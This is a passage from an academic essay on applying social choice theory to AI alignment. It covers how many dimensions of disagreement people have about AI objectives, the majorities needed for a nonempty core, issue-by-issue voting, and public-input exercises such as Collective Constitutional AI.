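The majority that guarantees a nonempty core rises from 51 of 100 votes in one dimension to 91 in ten. To apply this result to an AI system, a group first has to decide what it is voting on. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider several possibilities in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. One is the set of all parameter settings of a network, which they regard as conceptually intractable. Others are the possible responses to a prompt and the probability distributions over those responses. Developers more often work with weights on a few reward functions, or with the coefficients of one reward function. Depending on this choice, the number of dimensions can range from one to many billions.

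### Weights and features

If the weights on k reward functions sum to one, they have k − 1 dimensions. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains language models on three reward functions, for correctness, format and length. A vote on their weights would have two dimensions, and requiring 67 of 100 votes would guarantee a nonempty core. In one test in *LoRe* (2025), Bose, Xiong and colleagues simulate users who differ in how they weight ten reward models. Those weights have nine dimensions, so the guarantee would require 91 votes.

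A reward function can also be linear in d features. Each feature is a number that describes a response to a prompt, such as its length, and the reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a coefficient. The list of coefficients is the objective vector. If training subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model, the space of objectives has all d dimensions, because doubling all the coefficients makes the penalty matter half as much and so changes the system. Without such a penalty, only the vector's direction seems to matter, as with the lists inferred from the Moral Machine, which would leave d − 1 dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover that case, just as it didn't cover times of day on a clock, because the directions form a sphere, which is not convex.

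The features are often numbers inside a language model. The 2025 paper *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* looks for the main directions in which these numbers vary. It counts 2,048 directions for a small Gemma model and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, and writes any human preference as a weighted sum of them. With 4,096 dimensions, a group of 100 voters would need a unanimity rule to guarantee a core. In an electorate of a million, any rule that guarantees a core would let 245 people block any change.

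A linear reward also limits which outcomes can win. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive coefficient ranks them from highest to lowest and a negative one does the reverse, so only two of the six possible rankings can occur and the middle response never comes first. Choosing few features therefore lowers the required majority partly by excluding some outcomes, and whoever chooses the features decides which disagreements can come to a vote.

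When majority preferences between responses form cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues discard enough majority comparisons to break every cycle, though never a unanimous comparison. This produces a usable reward, but it overrides at least one majority preference.

### The policy as a point

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Policy Aggregation* lets people compare policies directly in a standard model, the Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states and actions, and it gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Everybody faces the same states and actions, but each person has their own reward function, which scores every action in every state.

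*Policy Aggregation* describes a policy by its occupancies rather than its action probabilities, which are awkward here because what a system does in one state affects how often it reaches the others. The occupancy d(s,a) is the share of time the system spends in state s taking action a. In the discounted case, step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is a number below one, so later steps count for less and the weights add up to one. A person's expected return from a policy is then the sum of all the occupancies, each multiplied by that person's reward for that state and action. Each person's preference is therefore linear in the occupancies, and a hyperplane through any policy separates the policies the person likes better from those they like less.

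Occupancies cannot be negative, and they must satisfy one equation for each state:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ)d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s′,a′,s) d(s′,a′)

The left side is the total time spent in s. The right side adds up the ways of reaching s, where d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s′,a′,s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Because these conditions are linear, the lists that satisfy them fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Dividing d(s,a) by the total time spent in s gives the probability of action a in that state, so each point of the polytope determines a policy.

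With S states and A actions there are S × A occupancies and S equations. None of the equations follows from the others. If the system uses only one action in each state, S unknown occupancies remain, and we can solve the equations whatever numbers we put in place of the starting amounts (1 − γ)d₀(s). We do this by tracing these amounts from state to state and adding up what passes through each one. The total stays finite because every step shrinks the amounts by the factor γ. If one equation followed from the others, their starting amounts would determine its starting amount, and we could not choose it freely.

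Each equation therefore removes one dimension, which leaves

S × A − S = S × (A − 1)

This assumes that the system can reach every state. If it can, a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state has only positive occupancies, so requiring occupancies to be nonnegative removes no further dimension. Each unreachable state lowers the number of dimensions by A − 1. A simpler count gives the same result, because the A action probabilities in each state sum to one, which leaves A − 1 of them free. With four states and three actions there are eight dimensions, and guaranteeing a nonempty core requires a threshold of 89 out of 100 votes.

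For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Bose and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Suppose there is one prompt, a two-token reply and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There is one state before the first token and 32,000 before the second, so the policy has 32,001 × 31,999 = 1,023,999,999 dimensions, one fewer than the number of possible replies. With a third token, the number of dimensions exceeds the number of people alive, so only unanimity could guarantee a core.

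### Three answers to one prompt

The core can be empty even in a small model. Suppose one prompt has three possible answers. The formula gives 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 dimensions, and a policy is a mixture of the three answers. Three groups of equal size each want the system to give a different answer as often as possible, and any two groups form a majority.

| Policy in force (shares of answers 1, 2 and 3) | Policy that replaces it | Groups in favour |
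|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1 and 3 |
| 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 and 3 |

The third vote completes a majority cycle. No other mixture is stable either, because two groups can always divide the share of the third group's answer between their own answers, so the core is empty. This resembles the vote on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, except that those blocs had Euclidean preferences, whereas here each group cares only about how often its own answer appears.

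With linear preferences, a change that benefits someone at one policy also benefits them at every other policy from which the system can make the same change. Suppose a winning coalition would agree to replace policy y with policy z. If a policy x gives every action some chance in every state, a small step from x in any direction is possible, so the same coalition would agree to a small step from x in the direction from y to z, and x is not in the core. So if any policy that gives every action some chance in every state is in the core, every policy is in the core.

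In the three-answer case, no policy is stable if two groups are enough to win, and every policy is stable if all three must agree. So the committee can't choose a threshold that protects a balanced mixture of answers without also protecting a system that always gives the same one. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a stable policy, if one exists, must rule out at least one action in some state, unless some voter is indifferent between all policies. A policy that gives every action some chance can be shifted slightly in any direction. Any hyperplane through it that contains no voter's gradient has a majority of the gradients on one side, and a small shift toward that side makes that majority better off.

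### Mixing behaviour and mixing weights

The polytope satisfies the theorem's premises because it is bounded, includes its faces, and is convex. It is convex because the average of any two points in it is also a policy, which a developer could produce by choosing between two systems at random at the start and running the chosen one. Linear preferences are convex and continuous, as the theorem also requires.

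The weak point is the assumption that people judge a policy only by its expected return. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question, fairness may count against always giving the same answer, since any one answer leaves out some relevant considerations. Someone who prefers a mixture to either answer alone still has convex preferences. But someone who thinks every user should get the same answer, whichever it is, does not, and may prefer always giving either answer to an even mixture.

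Preferences over the weights of reward functions are more fragile. Suppose a system can answer a medical question in full, answer in general terms or refuse, and two reward functions score each option.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0 |
| General | 6 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

If w is the weight on caution and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness, the system gives full answers when w is below 0.4, gives general answers between 0.4 and 0.6, and refuses above 0.6. In the earlier example of five voters and medical questions, two voters thought refusal best and general answers worst. They prefer both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 to w = 0.5, so their preferences over w are not convex. The three answers form the same majority cycle as before, so the core is empty. Because w has only one dimension, majority rule would guarantee a nonempty core if all voters' preferences were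 convex.

A penalty for departing from a reference model removes the jumps. The trained system then gives each answer with a frequency proportional to its frequency in the reference model times an exponential function of its weighted score. If the reference model gives each answer equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1, the share of general answers rises from 2% at w = 0 to 58% at w = 0.5 and falls back to 2% at w = 1. The same two people still prefer both ends of the scale to the middle.

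These two people care about something that neither reward function measures. No one who judged the answers by a weighted sum of the two scores would put general answers last, because that would require a weight on caution both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

### The dimensions on which people disagree

A policy can have billions of dimensions while people disagree about only a few things. Suppose each person's reward function is a weighted sum of the same k reward functions, with weights that sum to one. Each person's weights are then a point in a space with k − 1 dimensions, and we can apply Helly's theorem to this space instead of the space of policies.

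If the Nakamura number is at least k + 1, the same argument as for ideal points shows that the convex hulls of the winning coalitions' weights all share a point w. Suppose the system is trained to maximise the reward function with weights w. If every member of some winning coalition preferred another policy, that policy would have a higher return by each member's weights. Since w is a weighted average of those weights, the policy would also have a higher return by w. But the system already maximises that return, so the members of a winning coalition can't all prefer another policy.

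The required majority therefore depends on how many dimensions people's tastes have, not on the number of possible policies. If people differ only in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, the policy trained with the median voter's weight is in the core under majority rule, even for a system with billions of dimensions. A quality that everyone weights equally doesn't add a dimension. If everyone's weights on twenty reward functions lie on one plane, people disagree along only two dimensions.

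The reduction requires the shared reward functions to cover everything people disagree about. If they leave out small personal differences, the core may be empty, but the policy trained with w is still nearly stable. Measured by the shared reward functions alone, any coalition that could replace the policy has at least one member who gains nothing from doing so. If the omitted differences can change anyone's comparison of two policies by at most δ, that member gains at most δ. If people ignore gains of that size, as in Tovey's model, no coalition replaces the policy.

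### Counting dimensions in surveys of values

Several surveys place people on a small number of scales. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to represent each country. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 everyday chatbot prompts that the researchers wrote and chose one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. The other three were written to differ along one scale of values, with one at each end and one balanced.

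A policy that chooses among four responses to each of 60 prompts has 60 × 3 = 180 dimensions, so 100 voters would need unanimity to guarantee a core. Zhang and colleagues described each participant with only two numbers, which are positions on scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. They scored each chosen response 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores. If those two numbers captured all the disagreement, requiring 67 votes would guarantee a core.

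In all five countries, a substantial share of participants fell into each of the four quadrants, so the survey is evidence of disagreement on at least two dimensions. The spread is partly noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the scales, each participant's average on a scale rests on about seven choices or fewer, and someone who chose at random among the three written responses would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle. The survey also can't show that there are only two dimensions, because the researchers chose the scales in advance. Some of their other prompts covered gender roles and individual versus collective values. Four independent scales would raise the requirement to 81 votes.

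*EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can follow users' stated values, justifies using the same two scales by the finding that they explain 70–75% of the variation in values across cultures. But the voters in a public vote are individuals, and people within one country can differ in ways that country averages hide. The remaining 25–30% of the variation could also be enough to empty the core. *EVALUESTEER* calls the two scales a simplification and explains that it stopped at two because another two-valued dimension would have doubled its roughly 166,000 evaluations.

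Another theory of values leaves the number of dimensions open. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. If people can weight the ten values in any proportion, they can differ in nine dimensions, and guaranteeing a nonempty core takes 91 votes. But Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. If a position on the plane of the circle determined all ten weights, there would be only two dimensions, and 67 votes would be enough.

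The responses on offer also affect how much disagreement a study can detect, because people choosing among similar responses can't show that they disagree about values on which the responses don't differ. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models, and nearly all the scores for English responses fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values.

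The researchers then trained models to favour each end of the two scales, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 models. When trained on the dataset's original answers, the models beat the original models only about as often as chance. When trained on four deliberately different responses to each prompt, all written by one model, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses, so the experiment measures what a method can learn from the candidate responses, not how much people disagree. It suggests that a vote among similar options could make voters look more united than they are.

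### Estimating dimensions from people's choices

Other researchers try to find the scales in the data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared reward features learned from many people's choices. In a similar model by Bose and colleagues, a pretrained network turns each response into 4,096 numbers. Their method learns B reward functions of these numbers and, for each person, B weights that sum to one, choosing both to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights.

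Bose and colleagues tried values of B between 2 and 50 and kept the one that predicted best on held-out data, but they do not report which value that was. The disagreement in their data could therefore have anywhere from 1 to 49 dimensions, and the required majority could be anywhere from 51 to 99 votes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) nevertheless cites this line of work for the observation that a low-dimensional subspace can capture the diversity of annotators' preferences.

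The evidence for that observation is now much weaker. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred, against 62.5% for a single reward function fitted to everybody. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the released code. It formatted the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise the preferred response by its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues say their correspondence with the original researchers indicated that the error had affected the published figures.

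Eldagla and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then checking whether the personal part helps predict new choices. They used PRISM, with 1,029 users, and Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected with deliberately varied responses. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each, and they fitted between one and 20 shared reward functions. Removing the personal parts lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For users the model had not seen, learning a personal part from five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse.

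Read literally, this result would mean that people do not disagree in any dimension, and that the system everybody likes best is in the core under any rule. The method can detect strong disagreement. For 60 simulated people with planted preferences, one shared direction predicted 52% of choices, and each person's own direction predicted 91%. When the researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But they stress that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the network's 4,096 numbers encode differently. Even in the simulation, it matched only about half of the people to their own direction. In the real data it predicted about two thirds of choices, and the other third could be noise or disagreement that the model can't represent.

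These fits also have less data on each person than the size of the datasets suggests. In the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, the method learned from fewer than four comparisons per person on average, which is very little for estimating even a few weights. The fits need enough people too. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error that shrinks to zero only if the number of people grows, however many comparisons each person makes. A sample of m people can reveal at most m − 1 dimensions of disagreement. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Bose and colleagues learned the shared reward functions from 20 people, so they could have found at most 19 dimensions.

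Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a core exists. A dimension that matters on 2% of prompts hardly affects a model's accuracy, and cross-validation would probably drop it. But if people vote on the system's answers to those prompts, either of two equal camps can form a new majority with the help of a few people who care about that dimension. A model with three shared reward functions may therefore predict choices as well as one with ten, but still lead to the wrong estimate of the required majority.

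A list of named qualities can also overstate the number of dimensions. Eldagla and colleagues studied how their reward model represents eleven concepts, including safety, helpfulness, confidence and formatting, and calculated the effective rank, which is the number of independent directions weighted by how much each contributes. It was only 3.5, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. A committee voting on eleven weights may therefore have only three or four dimensions that matter. Greenberg's bound depends on the total number of dimensions, including slight ones, but by the argument about gains of at most δ, slight dimensions do little harm if voters ignore small gains.

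### What each estimate would require

The table converts each estimate into the majority that guarantees a core for 100 voters, assuming people judge a policy only by the listed dimensions.

| Basis for the count | Dimensions of disagreement | Votes required |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction, the literal reading of Eldagla and colleagues | 0 | 51 |
| Two shared reward functions, the fewest that Bose and colleagues tried | 1 | 51 |
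| Two cultural scales in the survey by Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 67 |
| All four scales in that survey | 4 | 81 |
| Schwartz's ten values as free weights | 9 | 91 |
| Fifty shared reward functions, the most that Bose and colleagues tried | 49 | 99 |
| Every direction inside Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 100 |

The last row is a different sort of upper limit, because the 4,096 directions describe how a model represents responses and would exist even if everybody agreed. The first row's count of zero dimensions is too low, since Zhang and colleagues found that people in every country chose responses with different values. The other rows give thresholds from 51 to 99 votes, and a group that picks one from that range is largely guessing.

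A better test would be to look for majority cycles directly. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered, but each person picked only a favourite among four responses. The data do not show how someone who chose the third response would have voted between the first and second. If people ranked all four responses, researchers could count how often majorities cycle on a single prompt, without assuming anything about dimensions. To find cycles that involve several prompts, researchers would need people to compare whole systems.

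Until such data exist, the shape of the distribution may be easier to establish than the number of dimensions. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% rule works in any number of dimensions if voters' tastes are suitably distributed, without separate peaks. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, participants' scores had a single peak near the balanced position. Noise of about 0.15 would not hide two large camps near opposite ends of the scales, so the survey is some evidence against such a split on these two scales. It doesn't rule out a split on questions the prompts didn't cover, such as whether an AI system should help with weapons research or discuss abortion.

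## Voting on one dimension at a time

McKelvey's theorem on majority cycles assumes that any point can be proposed against any other. Most real bodies are more restrictive. A legislature may rule out amendments unrelated to the bill, and a public consultation may ask about each principle separately. If a committee can change only one setting at a time, it often has a stable outcome even when its core is empty. That outcome depends on who defined the settings, and a majority may still want to change two of them together.

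### Separable preferences and the medians

A voter's preferences are separable if their ranking of the values on one dimension does not depend on the values of the others. If a voter with separable preferences prefers a caution of 2 to a caution of 0 when the system gives no political opinions, they must also prefer 2 to 0 when it gives many. Euclidean preferences are separable when the dimensions are at right angles, because the squared distance to the ideal point is a sum with one term for each dimension, and changing the value on one dimension changes only that dimension's term.

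When an odd number of voters have preferences that are separable across dimensions and single-peaked on each one, the median of their favourite values wins the vote on each dimension. Because preferences are separable, the results on other dimensions give nobody a reason to reopen an earlier vote. The committee therefore ends at the point made up of the medians, wherever it starts and whichever dimension it votes on first.

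Kadane (1972), in *On Division of the Question*, showed that even when packages are allowed, only the point of medians can beat all others. From any other point, a committee can replace one value at a time with the median, and each replacement wins a majority, so that point loses to at least one alternative. If no point beats all others, the point of medians belongs to the cycle whose members defeat everything outside it. That cycle may include every possible point, so belonging to it is only a weak reason to choose the point of medians.

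### The package that B and C prefer

In the committee of three, A's ideal point is (0,0), B's is (4,0) and C's is (0,4), where the first coordinate is caution and the second is readiness to give political opinions. The median on each dimension is 0, so the committee adopts (0,0), A's ideal point. A and C vote against any more caution, and A and B vote against any more political opinions.

B and C both prefer (2,2) to (0,0), as in the majority cycle from the first section. Kadane studies the parliamentary rule that lets a member demand separate votes on the parts of a motion. If the chair divides the proposal to move from (0,0) to (2,2), the committee rejects the change in caution and then the change in political opinions. It stays at (0,0) only as long as members can't propose changing both at once.

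The division has to be automatic because sometimes no member would ask for it. In Kadane's example, three voters decide on three measures, each of which taxes a different voter a dollar and gives the other two 30 cents each. Each measure passes two to one when voted on separately. Together they cost every voter 40 cents, so all three would vote for an amendment that drops the whole set, and none would want that amendment divided.

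The same can happen with AI settings once there are three of them. Suppose the committee also sets the length of answers, and the members' ideal points are (4,0,0), (0,4,0) and (0,0,4). The median on each dimension is 0, so voting on one dimension at a time selects (0,0,0). All three members would agree to change this to (1,1,1), which is 3.32 from each of their ideal points instead of 4.

### Weights that must sum to one

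Weights on reward functions don't fit this procedure well. If the weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour must sum to one, changing one means changing at least one other. In the earlier example of 100 voters, three nearly equal blocs each want all the weight on a different quality. The median favourite weight is therefore 0 for each quality, and three zeros are not a possible objective because they don't sum to one.

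The organisers could set the weight for humour to whatever the other two weights leave over. Euclidean preferences are then no longer separable, because raising helpfulness also lowers humour, and how much a voter minds that depends on the weight for harmlessness. If harmlessness has the weight m, the helpfulness bloc wants 1 − m for helpfulness, the harmlessness bloc wants (1 − m)/2 and the humour bloc wants 0, so the median is (1 − m)/2. Likewise, the median for harmlessness is (1 − h)/2 when helpfulness has the weight h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are one third, so equal weights are stable against any change in helpfulness or harmlessness alone.

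A committee that votes only once on each weight won't reach equal weights. Suppose it starts from 50% helpfulness, 30% harmlessness and 20% humour, and humour's share absorbs each change. Voting on helpfulness and then harmlessness gives 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, while the opposite order gives 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Repeated votes converge on equal weights in either order. A package that drops humour and splits its share between the other two would still defeat equal weights by 67 votes to 33.

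A stable point of this kind exists whenever each dimension has its own fixed range and voters' preferences are continuous and strictly convex. For any point, we can find the median of the voters' favourite values on each dimension while holding the others fixed, then move to the point made up of those medians. This is a continuous map from a box to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, where no majority wants to change any single dimension. Without separable preferences, there may be several such points.

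### Structure-induced equilibrium

Kenneth Shepsle made the general argument in 1979, in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. He objected that voting theories treated groups as collections of individuals with hardly any institutions, and he added three. A committee system divides the work, jurisdictions determine which committee handles which matter, and an amendment control rule determines how far the parent body can alter a committee's proposal. A structure-induced equilibrium is a point that loses to no proposal these rules allow. Every point in the core qualifies, since the rules only reduce the set of allowed proposals. Points outside the core may qualify too, as (0,0) does if each setting is a separate jurisdiction and amendments must stay within it.

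In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) point out that an outcome can keep a group in place once the group reaches it, without attracting the group from elsewhere. Outcomes in the core keep a group in place but do not necessarily attract it. With separable preferences, the point of medians does both, as long as proposals that change several dimensions at once are barred and somebody proposes the medians.

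Voting on one dimension at a time can lose its appeal when a committee has the power to block votes. Suppose B alone decides whether the level of caution comes to a vote, and anybody may propose any level once it does. B knows that a vote would end at 0, so B blocks it whenever the current level is between 0 and 8, because every such level is nearer to 4 than 0 is. Each of these levels is therefore an equilibrium. If the developer starts at one of them, it stays in place even though A and C would both vote to reduce it.

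### Who chooses the dimensions

Even without a gatekeeper, someone must decide what counts as one dimension. In *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, Feld and Grofman (1988) give the example of a university department that is hiring. It could vote first on seniority and then on whether it wants a theorist or an empiricist. It could instead vote on ideology and on the breadth of the candidate's questions. Both pairs may describe the candidates equally well but lead to different appointments.

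The committee of three could instead vote on the sum of the two settings and then on the difference between them. These dimensions are also at right angles, so Euclidean preferences are separable on them. The members' favourite sums are 0, 4 and 4, with a median of 4. Their favourite differences are 0, 4 and −4, with a median of 0. A sum of 4 and a difference of 0 give (2,2), the package that voting on the original dimensions ruled out.

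Feld and Grofman work out every outcome that some pair of perpendicular dimensions can produce. For this committee, the outcomes form two arcs between (0,0) and (2,2). Every outcome on the arcs other than (0,0) is nearer to both B and C than (0,0) is, so both would vote to replace the original dimensions with any others. The ideal points of B and C are not on the arcs, so neither can get their favourite outcome by changing the dimensions.

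In m dimensions, the outcome lies within √m radii of the yolk's centre. In two dimensions the limit is about 1.41 radii, and A's ideal point lies exactly at that limit. When the yolk is small, the choice of dimensions hardly matters, and Feld and Grofman suggest that participants may do better to tolerate the effects of that choice than to fight them. The guarantee is weaker with many dimensions, because the limit is five radii in 25 dimensions.

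Letting the committee vote on which dimensions to use doesn't settle the choice. Feld and Grofman note that with three voters, the possible outcomes form a cycle. In the example below, each outcome is the pair of medians for some choice of dimensions.

| Outcome (caution, political opinions) | Outcome that beats it | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (1.6, 0.8) | A and B |
| (1.6, 0.8) | (0.08, 0.56) | A and C |
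| (0.08, 0.56) | (2,2) | B and C |

Feld and Grofman still defend the procedure because it finds the point that beats all others whenever there is one, and otherwise ends near the centre with a result that looks justified on every dimension. They add that participants will probably not notice that a majority would prefer something else. That may suit a developer who wants the result accepted, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept it.

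### Fights over the rule

B and C have two votes of three, and only the rule against packages keeps them from adopting (2,2). If a majority can change the rules, they can lift the ban and then adopt the package. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) called institutions "congealed tastes". On this view, people's preferences over rules come from their preferences over outcomes, so an unstable vote on outcomes becomes an unstable vote on rules. Fiorina and Shepsle list other ways for losers to upset an equilibrium, such as inventing new options, redefining the dimensions or moving the decision to another body, and consider all of them common in politics.

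The usual reply is that rules change more slowly than policies. Riker himself called institutions "unstable constants" and thought them regular enough to study. Members who vote on many matters don't know which side they will be on in future votes, so they may keep a rule that hurts them today. Changing a rule may also take more votes than changing a policy.

Neither consideration matters much for the committee of three, which has only one decision to make. B and C know that the ban leaves them both worse off, because points in the triangle are on average about 3.06 from each of their ideal points, while (0,0) is 4 away. As long as packages keep the outcome inside the triangle, uncertainty about which one will win gives B and C little reason for restraint. A two-thirds requirement for rule changes wouldn't stop them either, since they are two thirds of the committee. Only a rule that gives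 A a veto would stop them, and the stability would then come from the veto. The reply is more convincing for a standing body that revises an AI system's objective every year and whose majorities shift.

### City-block preferences

Whether B and C prefer (2,2) to (0,0) depends on how they trade one dimension against the other. Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, consider voters with city-block preferences, who add up the differences on each dimension, as if walking along a grid of streets. By this measure, B is 4 away from (0,0) and also 4 away from (2,2), counting 2 for the missing caution and 2 for the unwanted opinions. C's distances are the same, so neither has a reason to vote for the package.

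No other package does better, because a package must add more caution than opinions to please B and more opinions than caution to please C. So (0,0) is in the core even though packages are allowed.

The argument works for any three voters in any number of dimensions, if they all give the dimensions the same relative weights. On each dimension, the median of three values lies between any two of them or equals one of the two. The point of medians is therefore on a shortest city-block route between any two ideal points. No other point can be nearer to both ideal points, because its distances to them would then add up to less than the distance between them.

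Humphreys and Laver prove that, with an odd number of voters and equal relative weights, only the point of medians can be unbeaten. In two dimensions, it is always unbeaten. In three or more dimensions with five or more voters, whether it is unbeaten depends on which side of the medians each ideal point lies. A voter gains from a small change on one dimension towards their side and loses the same amount from a change the other way. A voter who is the median on that dimension loses either way. The point of medians is unbeaten if no combination of small changes leaves a majority better off.

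For instance, if five voters have ideal points at (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and twice at (−1,−1,−1), the median on each dimension is 0. The first three voters are at a distance of 2 from (0,0,0) but only 1 from (1,1,1), so they use their majority to replace it. Stable medians, though, survive small shifts in opinion because most shifts leave everyone on the same side, whereas almost any shift breaks Plott's condition.

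Humphreys and Laver drew ideal points at random, 500 times for each combination, and estimated how often the medians are unbeaten.

| Voters | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 66% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 100% | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| 15 | 100% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

Stability in many dimensions is possible but rare unless the group is very small. It is more common when opinions on different dimensions are correlated. When Humphreys and Laver set the correlation at 0.9, the chance of stability for seven voters in six dimensions rose from below 1% to above 5%, which is still low.

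The requirement that all voters give the dimensions the same relative weights is the most likely to fail. Suppose B counts caution double and C counts political opinions double. Moving from (0,0) to (1,1) then reduces both B's and C's weighted distance from 8 to 7, so (0,0) loses. People may well care most about the dimension on which they differ from the others, which makes such trades possible. With three voters, two dimensions and random weights, Humphreys and Laver put the chance that an unbeaten point exists at one in nine.

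Whether people judge AI objectives this way is unknown. Humphreys and Laver cite psychological research which found that people add up differences when the dimensions are clearly distinct, and a few studies of voters in which the city-block measure fitted at least as well as the Euclidean one, but they call the question open for politics. Their simulations also suggest that when preferences are close to city-block, the set of points that beat the medians is small, though those points can be far from the medians. If preferences are even slightly closer to Euclidean, B and C again both prefer (2,2), though the gain may be too small for them to act on.

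### Asking the public about principles one by one

Public consultations on AI usually ask about written principles separately. Each principle is then a dimension with two values, included or left out. Kadane points out that preferences over two values are always single-peaked, so under majority rule the final list consists of the medians. Separability is harder to assume, because someone may want a system to answer questions about drug doses only if it also warns people to see a doctor. Voters can't express this in two separate votes.

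Votes on US state constitutions are a precedent for dividing a proposal into parts. Kadane lists nine states that put revisions to a popular vote between 1967 and 1969. California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island each submitted a single package, and voters rejected all five. Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania divided theirs into 37 parts, of which 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters favoured reform, but each provision had a few determined opponents, who could unite only against a package. Nine cases can't prove this, since states with more contentious revisions may have had other reasons to bundle them.

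The same arithmetic applies to a constitution for an AI system. Suppose 100 people vote on ten principles, and each principle has eight opponents who would reject any list that contains it. If no one opposes more than one principle, each principle passes by 92 votes to 8, but the complete list loses by 80 to 20. High approval for each principle is therefore weak evidence that the public would approve the whole list.

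Principles that fail in separate votes can also pass as a package. Suppose three equal groups each propose a principle that protects them, which raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 0.3. Each principle gets a third of the votes and fails. A package of all three would leave every group better off by 0.4, so it could pass unanimously.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and wrote most of them, but the organisers supplied the starting set and merged or removed statements afterwards. They kept the statements that had enough support across the opinion groups identified by the voting software. Participants could not trade one rule for another and did not vote on the finished list. Anthropic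 trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one principle, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

The 75% threshold in *Chain of Alignment* also applied to objectives one by one. A high threshold makes the problem of the three protective principles worse, because each can get only a third of the votes on its own and would need far more to pass. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each participant chose among responses to one prompt at a time and could not accept a worse answer on one prompt in exchange for a better one on another.

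In its public-input work of August 2025, OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes and decided which to adopt. No level of support obliged the company to make a change, and participants could not combine changes or put a rejected one to another vote.

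In these exercises the organisers were the gatekeeper, as B was, so a stable result is little evidence of whether the participants would have kept it. The organisers could test this by letting participants submit complete lists and holding a final vote between those lists and the one compiled from separate votes. If a rival list won, this would show that a majority preferred a package that the procedure had excluded.

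## Aggregation methods that always give an answer

A final vote between complete lists of principles may have no winner, because each list can lose to another. Developers seldom face this problem because most don't hold such votes. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a model to the comparisons and use the model to train the system. This produces an objective even when majority rule has an empty core. Researchers have proposed other methods for AI that also return a result for almost any group of voters. These methods all drop the requirement that no majority would prefer something else, but differ in what they require instead.

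### Reward learning and the Borda score

In the usual procedure, a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward function r to the choices. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

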